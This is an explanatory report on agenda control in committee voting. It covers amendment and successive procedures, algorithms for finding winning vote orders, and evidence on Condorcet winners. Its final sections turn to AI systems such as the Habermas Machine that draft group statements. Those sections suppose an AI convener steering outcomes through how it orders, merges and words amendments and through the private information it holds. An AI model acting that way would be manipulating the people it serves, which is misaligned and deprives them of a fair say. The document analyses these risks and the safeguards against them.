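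Ali and colleagues prove more generally that a finite number of extra rounds never hurts the chair, but that an unlimited number is never better for the chair than a single round. The chair therefore has a reason to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or tying the decision to something that cannot wait. The chair can announce the deadline after the process has begun, and when the group is dividing money, the chair needs only three rounds between the announcement and the end. A group with a real deadline, such as the start of a budget year, cannot allow unlimited rounds, but it can limit the chair to a single proposal. In the division of the £100, the chair would then get £50 instead of everything.

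Members could also agree to vote together. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer Z to W, and they would keep Z if they bound themselves to reject every proposal. If they couldn't enforce the agreement, the chair would offer Y in the last round, and voter 2 would have an incentive to accept it. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such blocs would reduce the chair's power, and what would happen if a committee controlled the agenda instead of one person.

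## How often an order that changes the winner can be found

Many agenda setters receive a fixed list of options and decide only the order in which members vote on them. Whether this gives them any power depends on the members' rankings, since no order can defeat a Condorcet winner under the amendment procedure.

### Computing a winning order

Bredereck and colleagues study how to compute, from every member's complete ranking, whether some voting order makes a chosen option win. They assume an odd number of voters and sincere voting, which they think is likely when cautious members do not know the order in advance. A setter could try every order, but ten options can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Levine and Plott's model has the same drawback, because the setter has to compare agendas one by one.

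For the amendment procedure, a quicker method has three steps:

1. Compare every pair of options and note which one beats the other.
2. Find the smallest group of options that all beat every option outside the group. A Condorcet winner forms such a group alone. Otherwise, a majority cycle runs through the whole group.
3. If the chosen option is in the group, follow the cycle from it through the whole group and introduce the options in reverse order, as in Miller's method. Options outside the group can go anywhere.

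An option outside the group cannot win in any order, because once a member of the group has entered the voting, only another member can defeat it. In the four-option example from the first section, the cycle runs from W through X, Y and Z back to W, so the setter can make any of the four win. The order that makes W win is again Z, Y, X, W. Miller identified the group of possible winners in 1977, and Bredereck and colleagues later added a fast way to construct an order that makes a chosen member win.

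For the successive procedure, the setter builds the list from the end:

1. Put the chosen option last.
2. Find an option that less than half of the members prefer to everything already on the list, and put it directly in front. It will fail when its turn comes.
3. Repeat until every option is on the list. If no remaining option qualifies, the chosen option cannot win.

If several options qualify at once, it does not matter which goes on the list first. The list only gets longer, and an option that cannot get a majority against a short list cannot get one against a longer list.

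Take three voters who rank the options P, Q, R; Q, P, R; and R, P, Q. To get Q adopted, the setter builds the order from the end. Q goes last, R goes before it because only the third voter prefers R to Q, and P goes first because only the first voter prefers P to both. P and R then fail, and Q wins. R cannot win even if it goes last, because the first two voters prefer both P and Q to R and would adopt whichever came directly before it.

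With the same voters, the amendment procedure always selects P, the Condorcet winner. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) gives the general rule that any option a setter can get adopted under the amendment procedure can also win under the successive procedure in some order. The reverse is not true, as the example shows.

With 100 voters and ten options, either method takes roughly 10,000 steps. The amendment procedure takes slightly more, which Bredereck and colleagues consider an advantage, but a setter with a computer would not notice the difference.

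### When some rankings are unknown

A setter who knows only part of the members' rankings can ask whether an option would win under at least one way of filling in the rest, or under every way. Bredereck and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are to answer.

| Question | Amendment | Successive |
|---|---|---|
| All rankings known: does some order make the option win? | Easy | Easy |
| All rankings known: how many extra voters would make it win in a given order? | Easy | Easy |
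| Some rankings unknown: could it win? | Hard | Hard |
| Some rankings unknown: is it certain to win? | Hard | Easy |

"Easy" means the work grows moderately with the number of voters and options. "Hard" means the work grows extremely fast in the worst cases with every known method, even when the order of votes is already fixed.

When parties vote as blocs, the difficulty lies in checking the ways the parties can divide. Suppose five parties have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 seats, and there is one independent. Under the successive procedure, the chamber votes on A, then B, with P last. The independent ranks the options P, B, A. All five parties prefer A to P, but the setter does not know where they rank B. For P to win, parties with at least six seats must rank B above A, so that A fails, and parties with at least six seats must rank P above B. The second group ranks A first and votes for it in the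 first round, so the two groups cannot overlap. P can therefore win only if the parties divide into two halves of six seats each, which is possible here as 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2. Four parties with 5, 3, 2 and 2 seats could not divide this way, so P could not win. Each additional party doubles the number of divisions to check.

This offers a small committee little protection. If two members' rankings of three options are unknown, there are only 36 combinations to try. Yang also notes that in experiments, supposedly hard election problems have often been solved quickly on practical cases. The setter's main difficulty is that the outcome of an order may depend on the unknown rankings.

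### A test on real ballots

Bredereck and colleagues ran their methods on data from PrefLib, a free online library of real rankings contributed by research groups. In December 2016 it held 315 elections in which every voter had ranked all the options, 136 of them with an odd number of voters. The number of voters ranged from 5 to 14,081.

For each of the 136 elections, they calculated the share of losing options that could have won in some order. For the voters who rank P, Q and R, this share is a half under the successive procedure, because changing the order can make Q win instead of P but can't make R win. Under the amendment procedure, the share is zero.

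| Options in the election | Elections | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 108 | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 6 to 242 | 28 | 3.4% | 9.9% |

An average of zero over 108 elections means every one had a Condorcet winner. A setter could not have changed any of these results under the amendment procedure.

Bredereck and colleagues' conclusion that successful agenda control is "very rare" under both procedures is too strong for the successive procedure. The 15.7 per cent is the average share of losing options that could have won under another order, not the share of elections in which the order mattered. An election with four options in which one loser could have won adds only a third to the total behind that average, so the order could have mattered in anywhere from 17 to 51 of the 108 elections.

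They also calculated the smallest number of extra voters needed to change the winner, averaged over many possible orders. With up to eight options, it was about 22 per cent of the original number of voters under the amendment procedure and 26 per cent under the successive procedure. With nine or more, it was about 39 per cent under both. These voters are added to everyone who cast a ballot, so the test is closer to packing a meeting than to strategic voting by existing members. Fewer voters are needed if they switch sides, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Overturning a majority of 60 to 40 takes 21 extra voters, but only 11 who switch.

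Bredereck and colleagues point out that none of these rankings come from parliamentary votes. The assumption that people vote sincerely may still hold in parliaments. They cite a 2014 study by Bjørn Erik Rasch, who found that members of the Norwegian parliament, which uses the successive procedure, very rarely gained by voting insincerely.

A more serious difference is that the options in a ranked ballot are fixed before anyone votes, whereas a member of a group voting on a text can write a new version after learning what the others want. Yang's results suggest that this matters most under the amendment procedure, even though that procedure resists reordering better than the successive one. Working out which options to add or remove so that a given one wins is easy under the amendment procedure but can be hard under the successive procedure.

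### How often is there no Condorcet winner?

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked a much larger collection of ranked ballots for Condorcet winners.

| Ballots | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Not all of the remaining cases are majority cycles, because a tie can also leave a group without a Condorcet winner. If many of the internet polls had few voters, ties would explain part of the gap between the polls and the elections. Ties also matter in small committees, where someone has to decide what happens when a vote is tied, as the flying club's board did.

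Evidence from surveys is more limited. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reviews a study of survey data from before the 2015 election in the Austrian state of Styria. The study found little evidence that voting methods passed over a Condorcet winner when one existed. How often no Condorcet winner exists is a separate question.

Theory based on random rankings suggests that cycles are much more common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), which studies training language models on majority preferences, proves that a cycle among the options becomes almost certain as their number grows. The proof divides the options into separate small groups, each with a fixed chance of forming a cycle. With three voters and random rankings, any three options form a cycle one time in 18. Thirty options can be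 divided into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43 per cent. With 300 options it is more than 99 per cent.

This is consistent with the ballots because real voters agree with one another far more than random rankings do, and because a cycle among unpopular options does not prevent another option from beating them all.

Recorded votes in parliaments rarely reveal a cycle even when one exists, but the rarity of killer amendments in the US House is at least consistent with the rarity of cycles in ballot data. Those data measure how often cycles arise when nobody is trying to create one. When several issues are at stake, McKelvey's theorem implies that someone who can add options will nearly always be able to create a cycle.

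### A setter who knows nothing about the members

Computing a winning order requires the members' rankings, but Curello and Sinander show that a chair can do surprisingly well without them. In their model, a committee ranks all the options, as a hiring committee might in case its first choice declines the job. The chair picks two options at a time, and a majority decides which ranks higher. If the committee has placed X above Y and Y above Z, X automatically ranks above Z.

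The chair starts with a vote between their two least favourite options. The winner is put to a vote against the chair's third least favourite, and so on, until the chair's favourite enters last. The winner of the final vote takes first place in the ranking. The chair then repeats the process with the remaining options to fill each lower place.

Curello and Sinander prove that this strategy leaves the chair without regret. Whatever the majority preferences turn out to be, no other strategy would have produced a ranking that was unambiguously closer to the chair's own. The strategies with this property are exactly those that avoid two errors. Suppose the chair ranks the options X, Y, Z:

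- **Missing an opportunity.** The committee has placed Y above Z. If the chair now asks about X and Y and X wins, X also ranks above Z without a vote. Asking about X and Z instead wastes this chance. If Z beats X, the chair's favourite ends up last.
- **Taking a risk.** The committee has placed Z above Y. If the chair now asks about X and Y and Y wins, X also falls below Z without a vote. The chair should ask about X and Z.

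In the four-option example, a chair who ranks the options W, X, Y, Z and follows this strategy uses the order Z, Y, X, W and gets W at the top. The calculation from complete rankings produced the same order, but the chair needed no information about the members to find it.

"No regret" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds if the committee is choosing only one option. Suppose the same chair faces different majorities, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, while W beats Y but loses to X and Z. The strategy produces a ranking with X first and W second. A chair who knew the majorities could use the voting order X, Z, Y, W and get W. Curello and Sinander's theorem still holds, because the full ranking that puts W first puts X last, which is better for the chair in one respect and worse in others. But if only the winner matters, the informed chair does better.

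The strategy also assumes that members vote the same way on a pair regardless of earlier votes. Curello and Sinander give reasons to expect this from committees that rank all the options. Members of committees that choose a single option may learn to look ahead, as they did in Eckel and Holt's experiments, and putting the chair's favourite last can then backfire. An uninformed chair therefore needs to know whether members look ahead, even though the chair may not need to know what they want.

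### Agendas that nobody plans

Brewer, Juybari and Moberly (2024), in *A comparison of zero- and minimal-intelligence agendas in majority-rule voting models*, study majority voting with randomly chosen agendas. In each round, a majority chooses between the status quo and a challenger, and the winner becomes the new status quo. Under the "zero-intelligence" rule, every option is equally likely to be the challenger, even if it would lose. Under the "minimal-intelligence" rule, the challenger is drawn only from the status quo and the options that would beat it. They calculate how often each option is the status quo over the long run, for simple cases of spatial voting and of dividing a budget.

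If there is a Condorcet winner, both rules eventually reach it and stay there. In a cycle the status quo keeps changing, but some options hold their place longer than others. Applied to the four-option example, with equal chances for every option on the list, the two rules give these long-run shares:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any option can be the challenger | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
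| Only the status quo or an option that beats it | 26% | 35% | 26% | 13% |

W, which every member ranks below Z, is in place only 10 to 13 per cent of the time, whereas a chair who sets the order and faces sincere voters can make W win every time. The second rule never puts up a challenger that would lose, but it leaves W in place slightly more often than the first rule does. Under the first rule, the group tends to stay with Y and Z, because each of them loses to only one option and that option seldom comes up.

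## Amendment votes on a statement drafted by AI

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, software that writes a statement for a group of people to agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Members can object to a draft, and the software then rewrites it, but they don't propose or vote on amendments.

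### Objecting without amending

A group takes about 15 minutes over each question:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The software drafts several statements (*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives the number as four), and the members rank them.
3. The software counts the rankings by the Schulze method, which selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement, again in private.
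4. The software uses the critiques to write a new set of statements, and the members rank those.
5. Each member chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how software selects which statements the members will see. One language model writes the candidate statements, 32 for example, and another uses each member's written opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. The software turns these predictions into rankings, counts them as votes and shows the members the winner or a few of the leaders. If it wrongly predicts that the members will dislike a statement, they may never see it.

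Members preferred the software's first drafts to statements by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. In three later sets of groups, members chose the revision over the first draft in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of final choices. People may like a text better because they have worked on it, so in another experiment, with 245 people, some of the new statements came from software that had not seen the critiques. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, so the critiques did improve the text.

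### Who decides what goes into the revision?

A member who objects to one sentence can ask for its removal but cannot make the group vote on the request. The software determines which critiques change the draft, and by how much.

The 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues estimated how the AI weighs majority and minority opinions when it drafts a statement. The researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers representing its meaning, placed it on a line between the two sides of the question, and calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions came closest to each statement. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in first drafts, equal to the minority's average share of group members, and 0.36 in revisions. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, which leaves the minority with more to criticise.

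A group might well want to give its dissenters extra weight, and most members preferred the revisions. But no member chose how much extra weight dissenters got. That depended on how the software handles critiques and on which members had complaints. The figure is also an average across groups, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out, so a minority in any particular group may have had much less influence.

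*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critiques of such systems and finds a common theme, that endorsement is not enough and participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents them. Amendment votes would partly meet this need, because they put specific wording to the group and record how many people supported it. However, the result could again depend on the order in which the amendments are voted on.

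### Systems that come closer to amendment votes

No published trial appears to have let people move amendments to an AI draft and vote on them. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 implement parts of this procedure, mostly with simulated members.

In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) have an AI mediator propose a compromise text to two groups of members at a time. Members who accept it form a new group around that text, and the process stops when a group contains a majority. In simulations with up to 1,000 members and one-sentence texts about global warming, the best mediator needed about five rounds on average, while one that proposed random sentences needed about 42. Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator has every member's ideal text, and they leave the case where members misreport their preferences to future work.

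Other designs let the members write the changes. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025), members propose paragraphs and approve or reject each one separately. Finanser and Talmon also tested their rules on simulated members. The procedure closest to a real amendment vote is in *Internal vs. External* (2026), where each participant can propose up to two amendments per round to a shared set of rules, and an amendment passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes. However, the participants are all language models, and they vote without debate.

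*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where an AI agent takes part on behalf of each human user. The agents can add complete statements to a common pool, and each agent ranks the whole pool. Users can correct anything their agent has written. However, a user who dislikes one clause of the leading statement cannot move to delete that clause and needs a complete rival statement in the pool.

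On the social network X, software has more control over amendments. X's Community Notes are explanations that volunteers attach to misleading posts, and since February 2026 a request for a note can also prompt an AI system to draft one. Volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system then "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement", according to X's announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8 per cent of these joint notes reach the status of "helpful", against 9.0 per cent of notes by people and 14.1 per cent of notes by AI alone. This does not prove that the joint procedure makes notes worse, because more than three quarters of the posts with a joint note had no note of any other kind, and these may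 be posts that few people care to rate.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers rate whole statements, and the statement with the highest average rating wins the round. The software then uses the lawmakers' feedback to write the next set of statements.

### Two amendments and five residents

An invented example shows what could happen if people did vote on amendments to such a draft. An AI system has drafted a statement in which five residents call for their high street to be closed to cars. Amendment A would exempt residents' cars, and amendment B would exempt delivery vans. D is the original draft, DA is the draft with only amendment A, DB is the draft with only amendment B, and DAB is the draft with both.

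| Resident | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | D, DA, DB, DAB |
| 3 | DA, DB, D, DAB |
| 4 | DAB, DB, DA, D |
| 5 | DB, DA, D, DAB |

Residents 1 and 2 want as few cars as possible, and resident 4 wants as many as possible. Residents 3 and 5 each want one exemption but think there would be little point in closing the street if both were allowed.

DA is the Condorcet winner, beating D and DB by three votes to two and DAB by four to one. Whether the group adopts it depends on the order of the two votes and on how members decide what to vote for. Sincere members might vote for the side that includes their favourite version, as Farquharson defines sincere voting, or compare the current text with the amended text.

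| How members vote | Order | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the side with their favourite | A, then B | A fails 2–3 | B passes 3–2 | DB |
| For the side with their favourite | B, then A | B fails 2–3 | A passes 3–2 | DA |
| By comparing the two texts | A, then B | A passes 3–2 | B fails 1–4 | DA |
| By comparing the two texts | B, then A | B passes 3–2 | A fails 1–4 | DB |

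In the first row, resident 5 votes against A because it would rule out DB, and residents 1 and 2 vote against it because they still hope for D. Only residents 3 and 4 support A. The group then adds B, and residents 1, 2 and 3 all prefer DA to the resulting text.

Under each habit, one order of the two votes leads to DA and the other to DB, but which order leads to which depends on the habit. A convener who wants DB therefore has to know which habit the members follow, much like the chairs in Eckel and Holt's experiments. Neither order leads to D or DAB under either habit.

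Voting on both amendments at once does not solve the problem. If each resident compares the draft with and without each amendment, both pass by three to two, and the group gets DAB, which four of the five rank last. If each votes for only the amendments in their favourite version, both fail and the group keeps D. Finanser and Talmon avoid this difficulty by assuming that a member's opinion of one paragraph doesn't depend on which others are in the document, but that assumption fails when exemptions add up.

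If D were the status quo, the outcome of the process that Briman and colleagues propose would also depend on order. In their model, a member accepts any text closer to their ideal than the status quo. Residents 3, 4 and 5 prefer both DA and DB to D, so whichever the mediator suggested to them first would win a majority and end the process.

### Which safeguards lead to DA?

If the vote on A comes first and members vote for the side that contains their favourite, the result without any safeguard is DB.

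Publishing everyone's rankings lets the residents see that rejecting A leads to DB and accepting it leads to DA. Residents 1, 2 and 3 prefer DA, so A passes by three to two and B then fails. If B comes first, the same three reject it and the group then adds A. Strategic voting therefore produces DA in either order. However, residents 1 and 2 have to vote for an exemption they oppose, and may have to explain this to neighbours who also oppose it, as northern Democrats would have had to in 1956.

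It also requires honest rankings. Suppose resident 5 falsely claims to like D best and the others believe it. With A first, residents 1 and 2 expect that rejecting A will leave them with D, because resident 5 would help them defeat B. They reject A, and resident 5 then votes for B, which passes. With B first, resident 3 expects that if B is rejected, A will fail too and leave the group with D, so they vote for B as the lesser evil. In both orders, the lie gets resident 5 their favourite, DB.

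**A motion to reconsider.** The group has adopted DB, and a majority would rather have DA. Whether a motion to reconsider helps depends on what it reopens:

- If the group votes again on A and keeps B, the choice is between DB and DAB. A fails by one to four.
- If the group votes again on B and leaves A out, the choice is between DB and D. B stays by three to two.
- If a member moves to replace B with A, the choice is between DB and DA. The motion passes by three to two.

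DB is stable against any single change, as the councillors' budget was when the rules allowed proposals on only one issue at a time. The motion has to cover both amendments at once, so a rule that lets members reopen only one vote at a time would not help.

Once the group has reached DA, no further replacement can win. But in a majority cycle, replacements can go on forever, and limiting their number would favour whoever proposed the last one. Finanser and Talmon prove that, in their model, no rule can both always maximise members' satisfaction and guarantee that the document eventually settles. They propose rules that make it harder for a paragraph to qualify as time goes on. In the residents' case, requiring four votes out of five to replace an adopted text would prevent DA from replacing DB.

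**Ranking all four versions.** Each resident ranks all four versions, and the group adopts the one that beats each of the others head to head. This gives DA without any order of votes, and nobody has to vote for an amendment they dislike. But other ways of counting the same rankings can give different results. If the version with the most first choices wins, the result is D, with two. Instant run-off voting repeatedly eliminates the version with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. Here DA, DB and DAB tie for elimination with one first choice each. Removing DB first leads to DA, and removing either of the others leads to DB.

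The Schulze method selects DA, but insincere rankings can affect its result too. If resident 5 moves DA to the bottom of their ranking, D beats DA head to head, and the overall result is a tie between D, DA and DB. Resident 5 would be taking a gamble, since they like D less than DA.

A bigger problem is the number of versions, which doubles with every compatible amendment. Ten amendments make 1,024 versions, and nobody will rank them all. Software could predict the missing rankings, but then the members would be relying on its predictions to limit its own influence. HABERMOLT has a smaller version of this problem each time an agent adds a statement that the others have not ranked yet. The software places the statement at the median of each existing ranking until the agents next review theirs. This placement can decide the winner, although Low and colleagues call it unbiased. Suppose DA is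 added after the residents have ranked D, DB and DAB. It can go in any of four places, none of which is the exact middle. If the software puts DA second on every list, DA wins. If it puts DA third, DA loses to DB by five votes to none.

**A random order.** A coin toss gives the group DA half the time and DB half the time. It is easy to run and stops the convener from choosing the order to suit a preferred result. But the bad order can still come up, and the residents have to be sure that the software didn't keep redrawing until it got a particular order. The draw should come after members have filed their amendments, so that no sponsor can word an amendment to suit its place in the order.

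If the voting order is fixed before members file amendments, the convener cannot tailor it to their preferences, but someone else may be able to. If amendments are voted on in the order of filing, a sponsor will file as late as possible if she expects residents to hold out for their favourites, and as early as possible if she expects them to compare texts. If the order follows the clauses of the draft, it depends on how the AI system arranged them. Taking the most far-reaching proposal first settles the order only if the group agrees on which exemption goes further. Whichever rule is used, the result is DA only if the rule happens to put the right amendment first.

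**A final vote on the whole text** compares DB with having no statement. It stops the convener from getting the group to adopt a text that a majority considers worse than none. If residents 1, 2 and 3 would rather have no statement than one with B in it, they defeat DB, and the group ends up with no statement even if all five would have accepted DA. If every resident prefers each of the four versions to no statement, DB passes unanimously and the vote changes nothing.

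The last vote would work better if the group went through the amendments in both orders and then chose between the two results. These would be DA and DB whichever way the members vote, and DA would win by three to two. This procedure takes five votes instead of two when there are two amendments. With more amendments, the number of orders grows so quickly that the group could try only a few.

| Safeguard | A first | B first | Main cost |
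|---|---|---|---|
| None | DB | DA | The order decides |
| Honest rankings made public, strategic voting | DA | DA | Some vote against their own view; one lie can upset it |
| Motion to replace the whole text | DA | DA | May never end if there is a majority cycle |
| Ranking all four versions, Schulze method | DA | DA | Too many versions with more amendments |
| Random order | DB | DA | A bad order is as likely as a good one |
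| Order fixed in advance | DB | DA | Sponsors or the drafter can exploit the rule |
| Final vote on the whole | DB | DA | May leave the group with no statement |

These results assume that members vote for the side that includes their favourite unless the safeguard changes how they vote. If they compare texts instead, the results in the four rows that contain DB swap places.

### Merging and wording amendments

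Besides ordering amendments, an AI convener may tidy them up, combine similar ones and suggest clearer wording, and each of these changes can affect the result.

Suppose the convener merges the two amendments because both concern exemptions. D then beats DAB by four to one. This looks like strong support for the original draft, although a majority would have accepted either exemption on its own. Combining the amendments can also help the group if the convener treats them as alternatives. The residents then choose between the two exemptions before deciding whether to adopt the one they prefer. DA beats DB and then beats D. Resident 4 can no longer get both exemptions, but DAB was the weakest version.

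The convener can also merge amendments into the draft without a separate vote, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does with critiques. If the machine wrote both exemptions into a revised statement and asked the residents only whether they accepted it, DAB could pass unanimously. In the Habermas Machine's last step, however, members compare the revision with the first draft, and DAB would lose to D. That step would not stop DB, which beats D by three to two. That 60 per cent is close to the 64 to 68 per cent in favour of the revision that Tessler and colleagues found in 2024. Their members may well have had the best revision available, but comparing two texts cannot rule out a third that most of them would have preferred.

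Wording may be the most useful of these powers because it is the hardest to notice. Say the convener broadens the exemption in A from "residents' cars" to "residents' cars and their visitors' cars", and the only change in anyone's ranking is that resident 5 now prefers D to the draft with A. D then beats the draft with A, the draft with A beats DB, and DB beats D. There was a Condorcet winner before the change, but now there is a majority cycle, so the order of the votes matters even if all five members look ahead. The result is the draft with the broader A if A comes first, and DB if B does. If members instead vote for the side that includes their favourite and B comes first, both amendments fail and D survives.

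A human chair would have to guess which phrase would change resident 5's mind. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that uses a language model to make such predictions. It contains interviews with 90 people about the minimum wage and about giving domestic applicants priority in hiring. When a user rewrites a policy, the model rereads every interview, predicts how strongly each person would support the new wording, and shows the change on screen. In a study with 44 students, those who could also hear the interviewees' reasons reported getting better at seeing other people's perspectives. Agora is meant for education, but a convener could use the same method to test wordings before a vote.

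Predictions like these are good enough to help with large groups. The model averaged 82 per cent accuracy on the two policies for which the interviewees' real positions were known. If it did equally well on a new wording and its errors were independent, it would correctly predict the majority more than nine times in ten in a group of 90 that split 54 to 36, but only about two times in three among five residents who split three to two. It may do worse on new wordings, because it had interviewed these people about the policies it was tested on.

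### What the convener knows and the members do not

In the Habermas Machine, members write to the software and never directly to one another. Tessler and colleagues chose this design in 2024 because it protects people from social pressure and lets them speak more freely. The software therefore receives everyone's opinions and critiques, while members learn about the others mostly through the statements it writes. If such a system also set the order of votes on amendments, it would have the information that a straw vote gives members, and could work out the best order at once. Without that information, members could hardly vote strategically.

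One remedy, which Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose for a different purpose, is to show participants the software's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. If all the residents could see one another's predicted rankings, this would amount to a straw vote, and they could look ahead to DA. It would also give resident 5 an easy opportunity to lie by "correcting" an accurate prediction.

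Without corrections, some members may count for less than others. The same paper warns that language models may be less accurate about people who do not write in standard English. HABERMOLT provides some evidence that the software can make a group look more uniform than it is. When agents wrote opinions from what they had stored about their users, the opinions in a discussion were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when agents had first interviewed their users on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views. But a convener whose predictions have this flaw would be likely to overlook someone like resident 4, or to find a clear winner where the real preferences form a cycle.

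An AI convener may also decide who discusses a draft with whom. The 2026 paper suggests including 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 tables of ten, having the software write a statement for each table, and merging the statements in groups of ten until one remains. Participants could inspect the text at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But whoever assigns people to tables also decides which opinions are in the majority at each one. Plott and Merlob's administrator kept the Condorcet winner out of the final vote with just two well-chosen subcommittees.
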